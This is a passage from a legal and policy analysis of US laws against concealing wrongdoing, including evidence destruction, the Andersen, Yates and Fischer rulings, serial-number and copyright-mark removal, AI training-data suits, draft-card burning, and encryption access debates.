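| Intent | Acting "corruptly" and, for acts against objects, intending to make the object unavailable or unreliable as evidence | Acting knowingly, with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation or other official matter |
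| Link to an investigation | An official proceeding, which need not have begun | Any matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction, or a bankruptcy case, including one that the person only contemplates |
| Maximum prison sentence | 20 years | 20 years |

Section 1519 applies more widely. An official proceeding includes a federal court case, a grand jury or a session of Congress, and many courts hold that an investigation alone is not formal enough to qualify. An investigation is enough for section 1519, and the Ninth Circuit's *19.4 Obstruction of Justice*, a model jury instruction, says the investigation may be "actual or contemplated". Section 1519 also omits the word "corruptly".

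Neither offence requires proof of the primary wrong, so prosecutors can convict someone who destroyed a document because they wrongly feared it was incriminating. That is easier to defend than convicting a depositor with clean money, because the person who destroyed the document intended to defeat an investigation, and investigators may need the document to find out that there was no crime.

The same Act requires accountants who audit public companies to keep their working papers for five years. Under section 1520 of the U.S. Code, those who knowingly and wilfully fail to do so face up to ten years in prison, and prosecutors don't have to show that the accountant was thinking about an investigation.

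### Arthur Andersen and routine shredding

Arthur Andersen's case arose under an older provision, section 1512(b), which forbids people to "corruptly" persuade others to withhold or destroy evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005) describes how the firm's staff came to shred their Enron files. In August 2001 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, opened an informal investigation of Enron. On 9 October, one of Andersen's lawyers wrote in her notes that an SEC investigation was "highly probable". The next day, a partner urged 89 employees to follow the firm's document retention policy, which called for destroying many papers. He added that if someone sued the day after documents were routinely destroyed, "that's great", because anything of interest would be gone.

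On 19 October, Enron sent Andersen a copy of a letter in which the SEC asked for documents. Andersen's managers repeated the reminders over the next few days, and staff destroyed large quantities of paper and electronic files. According to the government's brief, which Sanchirico quotes, they deleted at least three times as many electronic documents as usual.

A jury convicted the firm in 2002, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in 2005. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that persuading someone to withhold documents is not wrong in itself. A manager may ordinarily tell staff to follow a valid retention policy, even if the company adopted it partly to keep information from the government. Only people who know they are doing wrong can "knowingly" and "corruptly" persuade others to destroy documents.

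The trial judge had told jurors they could convict even if Andersen honestly believed its conduct was lawful. At the government's request, the judge had also removed "dishonestly" from the usual instruction and let jurors convict if the firm meant only to "impede" the government's fact-finding. The justices objected that this could cover innocent conduct. They also held that someone who persuades others to destroy documents is guilty only if they have a particular official proceeding in mind. Under Section 1512, the proceeding need not have begun, but the Court said it must at least be foreseen.

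The ruling did not establish that Andersen was innocent, and a properly instructed jury might well have convicted it, because the reminders came as its lawyers were preparing for an SEC investigation. But the ruling protects companies that delete files on a schedule with no particular case in mind, and it makes the intent requirement for the offence much stricter than the one for structuring.

### Yates and the missing fish

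John Yates, a commercial fisherman, caught undersized red grouper in the Gulf of Mexico. After an officer inspected his boat and found the fish, Yates told a crew member to throw them overboard, according to WILDLEX's *Yates v. United States*. A jury convicted him under section 1519 and a separate law against disposing of property to prevent its seizure. He appealed only the section 1519 conviction, arguing that a fish was not a "tangible object" under that section.

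The Supreme Court agreed in 2015 by five votes to four, but without a majority opinion. Justice Ginsburg, writing for four of the five, held that the object must be "used to record or preserve information", such as a hard drive. According to JD Supra's *SOX, the Destruction of Evidence And Dr. Seuss*, she thought covering every object would detach section 1519 from its purpose of fighting financial fraud. She also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve remaining doubts about a criminal statute's meaning in the defendant's favour. Michael Oxley, one of the two legislators for whom the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is named, had supported Yates, arguing in *Brief for the Honorable Michael Oxley as Amicus Curiae* that Congress had wanted to close loopholes concerning business records.

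Justice Samuel Alito cast the fifth vote on narrower grounds. He pointed out that the statute also forbids making a false entry in a tangible object, which makes sense only for something like a file. In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan replied that a fish is plainly an object one can touch. She cited Dr. Seuss's *One Fish Two Fish Red Fish Blue Fish* in support, according to ABA Journal's *Is a fish a 'tangible object'?*

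The dissent is more convincing about what makes concealment wrong. Throwing away a bloodstained knife defeats an investigation just as surely as burning a ledger. The strongest reason for the Court's result is the penalty, since section 1519 exposed a man who had discarded some small fish to twenty years in prison.

### Fischer and the Capitol riot

On 6 January 2021, a crowd attacked the US Capitol to disrupt the certification of Joe Biden's election victory. Prosecutors accused Joseph Fischer, a former police officer, of urging rioters to charge and of pushing police. One count against him was under section 1512(c)(2), which punishes anyone who corruptly "otherwise obstructs" an official proceeding, although none of his alleged conduct involved tampering with a document. *Supreme Court Rules in Fischer v. U.S.* (Pompilio, 2024) reports that the Justice Department used that provision in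 at least 355 cases about the attack.

In June 2024, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Fischer. The Congressional Research Service's *Fischer v. United States* (2024) explains that Chief Justice John Roberts read "otherwise" in light of the preceding clause, which lists ways of tampering with records and objects. He concluded that the second clause covers other ways of damaging the evidence or other things used in a proceeding, but not every kind of obstruction. A broader reading would have made the first clause unnecessary and might have exposed activists and lobbyists to decades in prison. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts to decide whether Fischer's conduct met the narrower test.

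Justice Amy Coney Barrett dissented, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Kagan. She argued that "otherwise" means "by other means" and that the word "corruptly" would protect innocent activists. Eliason (2024), in *Fischer v. United States*, similarly accused the majority of ignoring the text. Barrett's reading of "otherwise" is the more natural one, but her safeguard is uncertain because, as she acknowledged, the meaning of "corruptly" is unsettled. The three appeals court judges who heard Fischer's case disagreed about the word, and one proposed limiting it to people seeking an unlawful benefit.

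Whether or not the ruling reads the text correctly, it makes section 1512(c) more clearly an obstruction-based rule. Assaulting police to stop a vote is a serious wrong, but it does not hide another crime, and prosecutors can charge it as assault.

### Silence and evidence that never existed

People may also hide their wrongdoing by staying silent. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects them from being forced to incriminate themselves, and in a criminal trial neither the judge nor the prosecutor may invite the jury to hold a defendant's silence against them. A witness who gives a misleading but literally true answer usually does not commit perjury.

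The law generally does not require people to create evidence, and Sanchirico shows that many people take full advantage of this. Lawyers advise clients not to put things in writing, or to imagine every document on the front page of *The New York Times*. The Union Pacific railway, facing lawsuits over accidents at its crossings, told claims investigators that extensively documenting evidence served "no useful purpose".

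Failing to write a memo can hinder detection as much as burning one. One reason to treat them differently is that people leave nearly everything unrecorded, so a jury could seldom tell a guilty omission from an ordinary one, whereas burning files the day after a subpoena is much easier to interpret. Another is that a duty to record would burden people who have done nothing to invite suspicion. Avoiding records also makes a team work less well because, as Sanchirico points out, people write things down to make up for poor memory and to avoid misunderstandings with colleagues.

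This distinction makes the structuring offence look anomalous. An honest depositor who splits $19,000 into smaller deposits to avoid a bank report commits a felony, though he only prevents the bank from creating a record. Yet a company can usually delete its existing emails every ninety days without breaking the law, even if it does so partly to keep them from the government. The best defence of the difference is that Congress specifically required the bank's report, while nobody required most of the company's emails.

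### Disappearing messages

Many messaging apps can delete messages automatically after a set time, such as a day. This blurs the distinction between destroying evidence and never creating it, because users arrange for a message's destruction as they write it.

Suppose two traders at a bank set their messages to delete after one day when they first start chatting, because they value their privacy. Unless some other rule requires them to keep the messages, they are in much the same position as colleagues who talk in person. If they turn on deletion after learning that the SEC is investigating their trades, in order to keep the messages from the agency, they fall within the wording of section 1519. They may also violate section 1512(c) if they foresee a court case or grand jury.

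The right outcome is less clear if the timer was already running when the investigation began and the traders leave it on. Nobody deletes anything by hand, and neither statute specifies whether leaving a timer on counts as destroying a record. A prosecutor could argue that the traders kept sending messages because they knew investigators would never see them. The traders could answer that they were free to stop writing altogether, which would have left investigators with no more evidence than the timer did.

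The prosecutor has the better argument about messages that existed when the traders heard of the investigation, because the traders could have saved them by changing a setting. For messages sent later, the traders' answer is strong unless they had a duty to keep records. Legislatures could impose such a duty on particular occupations, as section 1520 does on auditors. That would be clearer than stretching the meaning of "destroys", and it would not affect the many people who use timers to protect ordinary private conversations.

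### How a penalty can improve concealment

Punishing concealment does not always reduce it. In 1990, the economist Arun Malik observed that a higher penalty discourages people from breaking the law but gives those who still break it more reason to hide. Lowering the chance of detection by one percentage point is worth $1,000 to an offender facing a $100,000 fine, and $2,000 to one facing a $200,000 fine. Building on this, Sanchirico argues that penalties for concealment discourage people from covering up a wrong but encourage those who still do to hide the cover-up as well.

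An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an offender gains 115 from a wrong that carries a fine of 300. The chance that police catch the offender is 50% without concealment, 20% if the offender spends 20 on concealment, and 10% if the offender spends 60. If police catch the offender, they also discover any concealment. The expected cost of each option is the chance of being caught multiplied by the total penalty, plus the money spent on concealment.

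| Penalty for concealment | Cost with no concealment | Cost when spending 20 | Cost when spending 60 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 80 | 90 | Offends and hides cheaply |
| 200 | 150 | 120 | 110 | Offends and hides better |
| 300 | 150 | 140 | 120 | Does not offend |

With no penalty for concealment, the offender spends 20 on hiding the wrong and makes a net gain of 35. A penalty of 200 adds 40 to the expected cost of the cheap method but only 20 to that of the expensive one, so the offender switches to the expensive method. The chance that police solve the crime then falls from 20% to 10%. A penalty of 300 raises the expected cost of the offender's best option to 120, which is more than the offender gains from the wrong.

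In this example, any penalty between 100 and 250 makes the offender hide better without stopping the crime. It would still deter some other people if they had less to gain. A penalty of 200 raises the minimum cost of offending from 80 to 110, so it deters anyone whose gain lies between those figures. Whether the penalty is worthwhile depends on how many people it deters compared with how many it makes harder to catch.

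### Covering up the cover-up

The example has only one layer of concealment, but Sanchirico argues that when the state punishes one layer, offenders add another. The rapper Lil' Kim lied to a grand jury about a shooting and then, at her perjury trial, lied to the jury about having lied. The investment bank Morgan Stanley, facing a fraud lawsuit, failed to hand over emails that a court had ordered it to produce, and then failed to hand over documents about that failure.

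Sanchirico calculates why a legislature might fail to solve the problem by punishing every layer equally. Suppose an offender can spend $1,000 on hiding a cover-up. This lowers the chance of a penalty for the cover-up by two percentage points, but creates a 1% chance of an equal penalty for hiding it. If both penalties are $400,000, the offender's expected penalty for the cover-up falls by $8,000, and the expected penalty for hiding it is $4,000. If both are $1 million, those figures are $20,000 and $10,000. Raising the penalties therefore increases the offender's expected gain from hiding the cover-up, after the $1,000 expense, from $3,000 to $9,000.

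In theory, the state could punish each layer of cover-up more severely than the one before. But courts would have to tell a third-layer cover-up from a second-layer one, while defendants tried to make them look alike. In practice, penalties usually fall with each layer. Under the 2005 sentencing guidelines, a typical first offender faced about eighteen months for obstruction. Obstructing the prosecution for that obstruction added about six months, and further layers seemed to add nothing.

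Courts can also respond by making it easier to prove the original wrong. In the Morgan Stanley case, the judge first shifted the burden of proof to the bank and eventually told jurors to treat as established that the bank had helped with the fraud. Sanchirico thinks this response makes the incentives worse, even though it seems fitting. Suppose an offender faces a $500,000 penalty, and a court punishes hiding evidence by raising the chance that the offender pays it from 50% to 90%. That adds only $200,000 to the expected penalty, less than the $500,000 the offender hopes to escape.

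Sanchirico concedes that a penalty may also reduce further layers of concealment, because someone who never shreds a ledger has no shredding to hide. Either effect could be larger, so the argument doesn't prove that obstruction laws increase concealment overall. He also accepts that penalties for concealment make the original wrong less attractive, and he does not propose abolishing them.

### Making concealment less useful

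Sanchirico's preferred alternative is to design investigations and trials so that each hour or dollar an offender spends on concealment achieves less. Suppose investigators change their methods so that spending 20 on concealment lowers the chance of detection only from 50% to 40%, and spending 60 lowers it only to 35%. The offender's expected cost is then 150 with no concealment, 140 after spending 20, and 165 after spending 60. All three exceed the gain of 115, so the offender is deterred. Because this works without a penalty for concealment, it gives the offender no new reason to hide the concealment itself.

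Courts already use this method against false testimony. Witnesses generally answer from memory, while the lawyer questioning them may use notes and software to check their answers for contradictions. Witnesses seldom see the questions in advance, and the lawyer can drop any subject they seem to have rehearsed well. Long sessions tire them until they make mistakes. Rehearsing a lie therefore helps witnesses less than it would if they could read out prepared answers.

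A cover-up also becomes riskier as it requires more people, because investigators can reward members who inform on the group. Prosecutors offer leniency to the first member who cooperates, and the tax authorities pay informants. An employee whose boss orders a mass shredding then has a reason to secretly keep a few documents, in case they help in a bargain with prosecutors.

A new investigative method has to reduce what efforts at concealment achieve. If it only makes concealment harder, offenders may respond by trying harder. For example, if investigators question one more witness, and $5,000 of coaching would completely neutralise that witness, they have only given the offender another reason to pay for coaching.

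Long interrogations and pressure to inform on colleagues can also harm innocent people, and an honest witness may contradict herself when tired. Sanchirico replies that lying is harder than telling the truth, so these methods burden liars more. He also notes that punishing obstruction requires many of the same tactics, plus a second investigation and proof of the defendant's state of mind. This is a good argument for trying better procedure before longer sentences, but it is mainly theoretical. Sanchirico admits that there is little systematic evidence about how much offenders spend on concealment.

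### Concealment that nobody can punish

Offenders can also switch from one kind of concealment to another, a problem that Sanchirico leaves aside. *(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment*, a paper co-written by the legal scholar Jacob Nussim, examines what happens when the state can punish only some kinds. The state cannot practically punish people for never creating evidence, and the constitution sometimes prevents it from punishing concealment. The paper finds that deterring one kind of concealment does not necessarily reduce concealment overall or deter more of the original crimes. It may be better to leave some punishable kinds unpunished, or even to subsidise them.

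Suppose, for example, that a company's managers discuss an illegal scheme by email and shred the printouts. People who shred documents are careless, and investigators often recover a copy from a server or a disgruntled employee. To avoid a severe new penalty for shredding, the managers start discussing the scheme only on walks in the park. They now obey the obstruction law, but investigators have nothing to recover.

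The finding shows only that this outcome is possible. Large frauds are hard to run without records, and managers who stop writing things down may also make mistakes that expose them. But the finding undermines the assumption that a ban that reduces shredding must also help investigators.

### The ban against the six questions

Section 1519 covers any matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction, and its twenty-year maximum is the same whether the primary wrong is a murder on federal land or a breach of fishing rules. Judges can impose much less, but a prosecutor can still use the maximum to press a minor offender into pleading guilty.

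The intent requirement is the ban's greatest strength and the reason it catches few innocent acts. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant meant to obstruct an official matter, not just to avoid creating a record. After *Arthur Andersen*, a conviction for corruptly persuading others also requires consciousness of wrongdoing. Most people who delete files want to save space or protect their privacy, so they commit no offence. Some companies probably keep more files than they need for fear of prosecution, but this harms them much less than losing lawful money harms a shopkeeper.

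It is uncertain how much evidence the ban preserves. Successful destruction often leaves nothing to find, so prosecutors mostly see the clumsy cases. TRAC's *Destruction, alteration, or falsification of records in Federal investigations and bankruptcy*, which compiles government data, counted only 12 prosecutions under section 1519 in the 2025 fiscal year up to March. This figure probably omits cases in which it was a secondary charge, and it doesn't measure how many people the law deterred. Sanchirico's and Nussim's arguments give reason to doubt that longer sentences would preserve much more evidence.

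Rules against destroying or falsifying evidence mainly burden people who choose to do it. Businesses also have to pay for lawyers and storage when they learn of an investigation and must suspend routine deletion, which large firms can afford more easily than small ones.

Congress could narrow the ban without losing much by requiring prosecutors under section 1519 to prove that the defendant had a particular investigation in mind. It could also set a lower maximum sentence for hiding minor offences. The Model Penal Code, a set of model laws that the American Law Institute published in 1962, provides a precedent for lighter penalties by treating general obstruction of government as a misdemeanour. With these changes, Congress could extend the ban to all physical evidence, including fish, without exposing someone like Yates to twenty years in prison.

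## Removing serial numbers and copyright marks

Eighteenth-century English law made it a serious crime to obliterate the marks on shipwrecked goods. A mark on a cask or bale identified the owner, who then had some chance of getting the goods back. Bentham called obliterating a mark a presumed offence because, as Bystranowski and Mungan explain, doing so indicated an intention to steal. The inference was fairly safe, since an honest finder who hoped for a reward from the owner had good reason to leave the mark alone.

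Modern American law protects serial numbers on guns and authors' names on creative works, and it protected draft cards during the Vietnam War. Honest people have more reason to remove some of these marks than others, and the laws differ in how much they allow for that.

### How police trace a gun

Section 922(k) of Title 18 makes it a crime to possess a gun while knowing that its serial number has been removed or altered. The gun must have crossed a state or national border at some point, as most have. The maximum sentence is five years. Prosecutors don't have to show who removed the number or that the defendant wanted to hide a crime. Congress has required serial numbers only since 1968, and older guns that never had one are exempt.

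When police recover a gun, they can send its description and serial number to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). The United States has no national register of gun owners, so ATF starts with the manufacturer, which looks up the wholesaler that bought the gun. The wholesaler names the shop, and the shop looks up its customer. The trace usually ends there, because federal law does not require private sellers to record their sales. If the gun has since been resold, police may learn only the name of someone who sold it years ago.

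ATF's figures for 2017 to 2021 suggest that it identified a buyer in roughly three-quarters of traces. Damaged serial numbers explain few of the failures. In the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Randy Price* (2024), the majority cited an ATF report as showing that fewer than 3% of the guns submitted for tracing in those years had obliterated numbers, which would account for at most about one failure in eight. A dissenting judge described the figure as 2.5% of the guns that ATF could not trace to a buyer, or one failure in forty. ATF had withdrawn the report and reissued it with different figures after judges asked about inconsistencies. Both percentages may be too low, since police have little reason to request a trace when they cannot read the serial number.

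### Marzzarella and the value of tracing

In 2006, an undercover Pennsylvania state trooper paid Michael Marzzarella $200 for a pistol with a partly obliterated serial number. Marzzarella later sold the trooper a second gun and told him that its number could be removed too. Prosecutors charged Marzzarella only with possessing the first pistol, and he received nine months in prison. He appealed, arguing that section 922(k) violated his Second Amendment right to bear arms.

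The Third Circuit's *United States v. Marzzarella* (2010) upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny and added that it would also survive strict scrutiny. Marzzarella had argued that tracing could not be a compelling interest when Congress had not provided for tracing guns past their first retail sale. The court replied that, besides identifying suspects, tracing shows which regions and dealers supply traffickers and how long guns take to get from a shop to a crime.

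Marzzarella also called the law over-inclusive, because laboratories can sometimes recover a number someone has tried to remove, as they could with the one on his gun. The court answered that Congress may discourage people from having guns that are harder to trace, even if some attempts to hide the number fail. This reply is sound, because an offence that depended on whether a laboratory succeeded would reward people for removing numbers thoroughly.

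The opinion is weaker where it claims that the law will hardly ever burden anyone except people with criminal plans. The judges had no data on who owns guns with their serial numbers removed, and relied on being unable to think of a lawful reason to prefer one. Their claim that the burden is light is stronger, because a gun with a serial number works just as well for self-defence.

### Price and the inherited gun

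In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the Supreme Court told judges to stop weighing the benefits of gun laws against their burdens. They must now ask whether the text of the Second Amendment covers the conduct and, if it does, whether the law fits the country's historical tradition of regulating guns. Under this test, a court can decide whether section 922(k) is constitutional without asking how much tracing helps the police.

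A few months later, Judge Joseph Goodwin of West Virginia struck the law down. Police had found a handgun with an obliterated serial number in Randy Price's car. Goodwin dismissed the charge over the serial number, but not the charge of possessing a gun as a convicted felon. According to FindLaw, he noted that no law required serial numbers when the states ratified the Second Amendment in the eighteenth century. He also imagined a law-abiding man who buys a gun, removes its number with no ill intent and leaves the gun to his daughter, who displays it in his memory. Both would be guilty under section 922(k).

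The Fourth Circuit reversed Goodwin in August 2024 by thirteen votes to two. A nine-judge majority held that the Second Amendment protects only weapons in common use for lawful purposes, and that guns with obliterated serial numbers are not among them. A red or green gun would still be protected, because its colour doesn't make it more useful for crime. The majority replied to Goodwin's example that the daughter would be guilty only if she knew the number was missing, and that one conceivable lawful use does not make such uses common. This may settle the constitutional question, but it doesn't help the daughter, because in the example she knows the number is missing.

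In dissent, Judge Roger Gregory objected that the law covers even numbers worn away through ordinary use. He also warned that it would fall heavily on Black and Hispanic men, whom police stop more often. An obliterated number can also lengthen the sentence for other gun offences. Gregory described an offender with little criminal history whose recommended sentence would rise from 10–16 months to 21–27 months.

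The other dissenter, Judge Julius Richardson, criticized the majority for reasoning from statistics that if even criminals seldom have these guns, law-abiding people must seldom have them either. He called this "a remarkable leap in logic", since the two groups own guns for different reasons. He suggested that some people might keep an unmarked gun because they dislike the government tracking their purchases, just as many law-abiding people prefer encrypted messaging. He was right that the majority's conclusion didn't follow, but he admitted he did not know whether such owners exist.

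Both sides had little evidence. The government relied on a 1996 study of young people and guns in Boston, which listed only three reasons to remove a serial number, all connected with crime. But Richardson pointed out that in the same study, guns that police linked to more serious offences were 50% less likely to have obliterated numbers than guns from cases of mere possession. The researchers thought that serious offenders probably preferred old or stolen guns, while others may have acquired unmarked ones out of fear. If so, section 922(k) may often apply to people who are breaking some gun law but are not planning a robbery or murder.

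Two more appeals courts have since upheld the law. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Gomez* (2025) held that the law does not burden self-defence because people can still own an identical gun with a number. In January 2026 the Seventh Circuit upheld the conviction of a drug dealer who had admitted scratching off the number. According to FindLaw's *United States of America v. Jose Reyna*, the judges assumed that the Second Amendment might cover his gun but found a long tradition of marking and tracking weapons. George Washington had army equipment stamped to prevent theft. An 1805 Massachusetts law required inspectors to stamp gun barrels that passed a test, and set a fine of $20 to $50 for altering the stamp. Washington's practice is the closer precedent, because the Massachusetts stamp certified the barrel's quality and was not meant to help solve crimes.

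The Supreme Court declined to hear Price's case in 2025. It declined to hear Gomez's in March 2026, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *SCOTUS Gun Watch 7/27/2026* (2026). These refusals leave the rulings in place but do not mean the justices agree with them.

### Removing an author's name

Section 1202(b) of Title 17 protects copyright management information, which includes a work's title, its author's name and its licence terms. Congress enacted it in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. *Beyond Infringement* (Bersh, 2026) describes the section's original purpose as ensuring that internet users would know the terms attached to a work. The information also helps copyright owners find and prove unauthorised copying.

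The section forbids people to intentionally remove or alter this information without permission, or to distribute copies knowing that someone has removed it. They are liable only if they also know that doing so will "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" an infringement (quoted by the law firm Venable, 2024). In a civil lawsuit, reasonable grounds to know are enough. Criminal penalties apply only to people who act wilfully and for financial gain.

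Suppose a blogger has a photographer's permission to use a picture and crops the photographer's name out of the corner to make it fit the page. She removed the name deliberately, but she has no infringement to conceal, so she meets only one of the two requirements. A second blogger, who copies the picture without permission and crops out the name so that the photographer won't find the copy, meets both.

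The Ninth Circuit applied the second requirement strictly in *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018). Two photographers sued a company whose software removed information from property photographs when estate agents uploaded them. The photographers argued that removing it might help somebody infringe their copyright. The court held that this general possibility was not enough and that they had to show the company knew, or had reason to know, that infringement was likely. Many programs discard such information when they shrink an image, so without this requirement the section could have covered much ordinary software.

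However, the person who removed the name may also be the infringer. In *Mango v. BuzzFeed* (2020), the Second Circuit upheld a judgment against the news site BuzzFeed, which had used a photograph without permission and replaced the photographer's credit with another name. BuzzFeed argued that it had not known this would lead anyone else to infringe. The court held that concealing BuzzFeed's own infringement was enough.

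### Suits against AI developers

Writers and programmers have used section 1202(b) to sue companies that train AI systems on their work, and judges have disagreed about what plaintiffs must prove. In November 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed a claim by the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet that OpenAI had stripped authors' names from articles before training on them, finding that the sites had not shown any concrete harm from the removal. Another judge in the same district let a similar claim by the news site The Intercept go ahead.

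In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), Meta defeated a claim under section 1202(b) because the statute requires a connection to an actual or expected infringement. Authors alleged that Meta had removed copyright notices from their books to hide its use of them as training data. The judge had already ruled, on the evidence before him, that the training was fair use, meaning lawful copying without permission, so he held that removing the notices could not have concealed an infringement. By contrast, someone who destroys a document because they wrongly believe it is incriminating can still be guilty of evidence tampering.

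*Doe v. GitHub* raises the separate question of whether the information has to be missing from an identical copy. Programmers who had published code on GitHub sued the website, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI, saying that the coding assistant Copilot produced code similar to theirs without the names and licence terms. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024), the judge dismissed these claims because the programmers had not plausibly alleged identical copying. They appealed, and Eslinger's *9th Circ. Mulls DMCA Claim Against Microsoft And OpenAI* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit heard arguments in February 2026.

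The digital rights group EFF (2025) supports the requirement of identical copying. It argues that the section covers removing information from an existing work, not leaving it out of a new one. It also notes that the programmers never claimed Copilot's output infringed their copyright. STM, an association of academic publishers, replies that the requirement conflicts with the statute's wording and purpose.

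EFF is right that a missing name conceals nothing if the new work is lawful. But if the rule required an identical copy, a plagiarist could escape it by changing a few words. The knowledge requirement is a better way to protect lawful works, because it protects someone who writes a new program but still covers someone who disguises a stolen one.

### Banning the tools as well

Section 1201, from the same 1998 Act, protects digital locks such as the encryption on a film disc. It forbids people to bypass a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, or to make or sell tools designed mainly for that purpose. Unlike section 1202(b), it does not expressly require knowledge of infringement, so someone who breaks the lock on a film they have bought may violate it without meaning to make an illegal copy.

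Courts disagree about whether the section requires a connection to copyright infringement. In 2004 the Federal Circuit held that it does and refused to apply it to a company that sold replacement remote controls for garage doors. The door opener's manufacturer had complained that the remotes bypassed a lock on its software, but people who open their own garages are not infringing copyright. The Ninth Circuit rejected that requirement in 2010.

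Congress made conditional exceptions for encryption research and security testing. An encryption researcher must first try in good faith to get permission, and a court may consider whether the researcher has suitable training or employment. The Librarian of Congress also grants temporary exemptions every three years. The next round is due in 2027, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026). These temporary exemptions let people bypass a lock but don't let anyone sell the tools to do it, so a person with the right to bypass a lock may have no lawful way to buy what they need.

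The case of Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, shows how a ban on tools can affect research. In 2000 a music industry group invited the public to try to remove watermarks from songs. Felten's team did so and planned to publish its methods. In April 2001 the researchers withdrew their paper after the industry warned that publishing it could violate the Act. They presented the work four months later, after the industry said it would not sue. Publishing a method for removing a watermark can help pirates, but people who rely on the watermark also learn that it doesn't work.

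### Burning a draft card

During the Vietnam War, American men who had registered for the draft had to carry a certificate proving it. In 1965 Congress made knowingly destroying or mutilating the certificate a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The following March, David O'Brien burned his on the steps of a courthouse in South Boston, in front of a crowd that included FBI agents. He said he wanted to persuade other people to oppose the war.

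The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968) by seven votes to one. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that the government may restrict conduct that expresses a message if the rule meets four conditions:

1. The government has the constitutional power to make the rule.
2. The rule furthers an important or substantial interest.
3. That interest is unrelated to suppressing free expression.
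4. The rule restricts expression no more than is essential to further that interest.

Warren thought the ban helped the draft run smoothly. The certificate was quick proof that a man had registered, and it reminded him to report a change of address. Destroying certificates also made it harder to detect forged or altered ones. Warren found O'Brien guilty because he had frustrated these interests, not because of what he was saying.

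The main criticism is that Congress was aiming at protesters. Prosecutors could already charge men who did not carry their certificates. Congress acted after a series of public card burnings, and committees in both houses complained in their reports about people who defiantly destroyed their cards. The appeals court had held the 1965 ban unconstitutional because it singled out protesters. Warren replied that courts should not strike down an otherwise valid law because of its supporters' motives, since one legislator's speech does not show why hundreds of others voted for it.

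Warren had a point that motive is hard to prove, but he accepted the government's practical reasons too easily. The draft board kept its own records, and a man who burns his card in front of FBI agents is not trying to avoid detection. A ban on destroying cards to deceive officials would have covered most of the harm Warren described without applying to O'Brien. Warren's test is still useful for later bans on removing marks, as long as courts check whether each ban helps detection in practice.

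### The six questions applied to marks

The primary wrongs range from murder to copying a photograph without paying, so burdening innocent people is easiest to justify under the gun law. That justification is needed because the law's intent requirement is weak. Someone who inherits a gun can know that its number is missing without wanting to hide a crime. Section 1202(b) concerns less serious wrongdoing but ties the offence to it much more closely.

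This difference is partly justified because honest people remove copyright marks more often than serial numbers. They rarely have a reason to file the number off a gun, although they may acquire a gun whose number somebody else has filed off. But people crop photographs and shrink image files all the time, and some remove their names to protect their privacy. If section 1202(b) required only a deliberate removal, it would probably catch far more harmless people than section 922(k) does. Burning a draft card also had an obvious innocent purpose, political protest, which the First Amendment specially protects.

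It is unclear how much evidence these laws preserve. A criminal who wants to avoid a trace can use a stolen gun, whose intact number leads police only to its previous owner. Copyright owners can often recognise their work without a name on it, and software can search for matching pictures. Marks are most useful when investigators have no other practical way to find out where something came from.

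Leaving a serial number in place takes a gun owner almost no effort. The law mainly burdens people whom police catch with an unmarked gun, including some who did not remove the number. Section 1202(b)'s narrowness burdens photographers and authors, who must prove what the person who removed their names knew. This can be hard without the money for a long lawsuit.

Congress could narrow section 922(k) while keeping guns traceable. It could let people who inherit an unmarked gun register it and have a new number engraved. It could also let defendants avoid conviction by proving that they acquired the gun innocently and planned to register and renumber it. The longest sentences could be reserved for people who remove a number to hide a crime.

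A ban on tools needs a separate justification. Section 922(k) does not restrict files or drills, which is sensible because nearly everyone who buys them has a lawful use for them. A ban is easier to defend if it covers only tools with little use except hiding wrongdoing, and only sellers who know that buyers will use them for that. It should also protect people who test whether a mark can withstand removal, without requiring permission from the company whose mark they are testing.

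## Encryption and the demand for government access

Unlike people who destroy a trace by grinding off a serial number or shredding a ledger, people who use an encrypted messaging app have usually done nothing except install it. Governments have nevertheless tried since the early 1990s to make technology companies keep a way for police to read what their customers encrypt.

### What encryption keeps from investigators

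Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. Many email services hold the keys to their customers' messages, so they can hand over readable copies when a court orders it. With end-to-end encryption, only the users' devices hold the keys. When Maria writes to Tom on Signal or WhatsApp, her phone scrambles the message using a public key from Tom's phone. Only a matching private key, which never leaves his phone, can unscramble it. The company cannot read the message it passes on, though it may know who wrote to whom and when.

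*Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) uses the term "exceptional access" for a built-in way for authorities to read encrypted data. Critics call it a backdoor. Unlike a ban on hiding a crime, a law requiring exceptional access applies to the company, before anyone has done anything wrong. WhatsApp would have to keep Maria's messages readable in case she turns out to be a drug dealer. Her messages would be less secure even if she isn't one and has broken no rule.

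### Three designs and their security costs

Under one design, key escrow, a third party holds a copy of every key and releases keys when police produce a warrant. Abelson and fourteen other computer scientists and security experts explain that this undoes a protection called forward secrecy. Modern messaging apps keep creating new keys and deleting old ones, so a thief who steals today's key cannot read last year's messages. An escrow system must be able to recover the old keys, so anyone who breaks into it can read whatever the police could. Engineers would normally keep such a valuable secret offline or split it among several holders, but both precautions are impractical because police want access quickly.

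Another design lets the company read the data. It can hold its customers' keys or change its app to copy a suspect's messages. In 2018 two technical officials at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, suggested that a company could silently add police to a chat as an extra participant. The encryption would still work, but the app would have to deceive its users about who was in the conversation. A hacker or dishonest employee who gained control of that function could join chats unseen.

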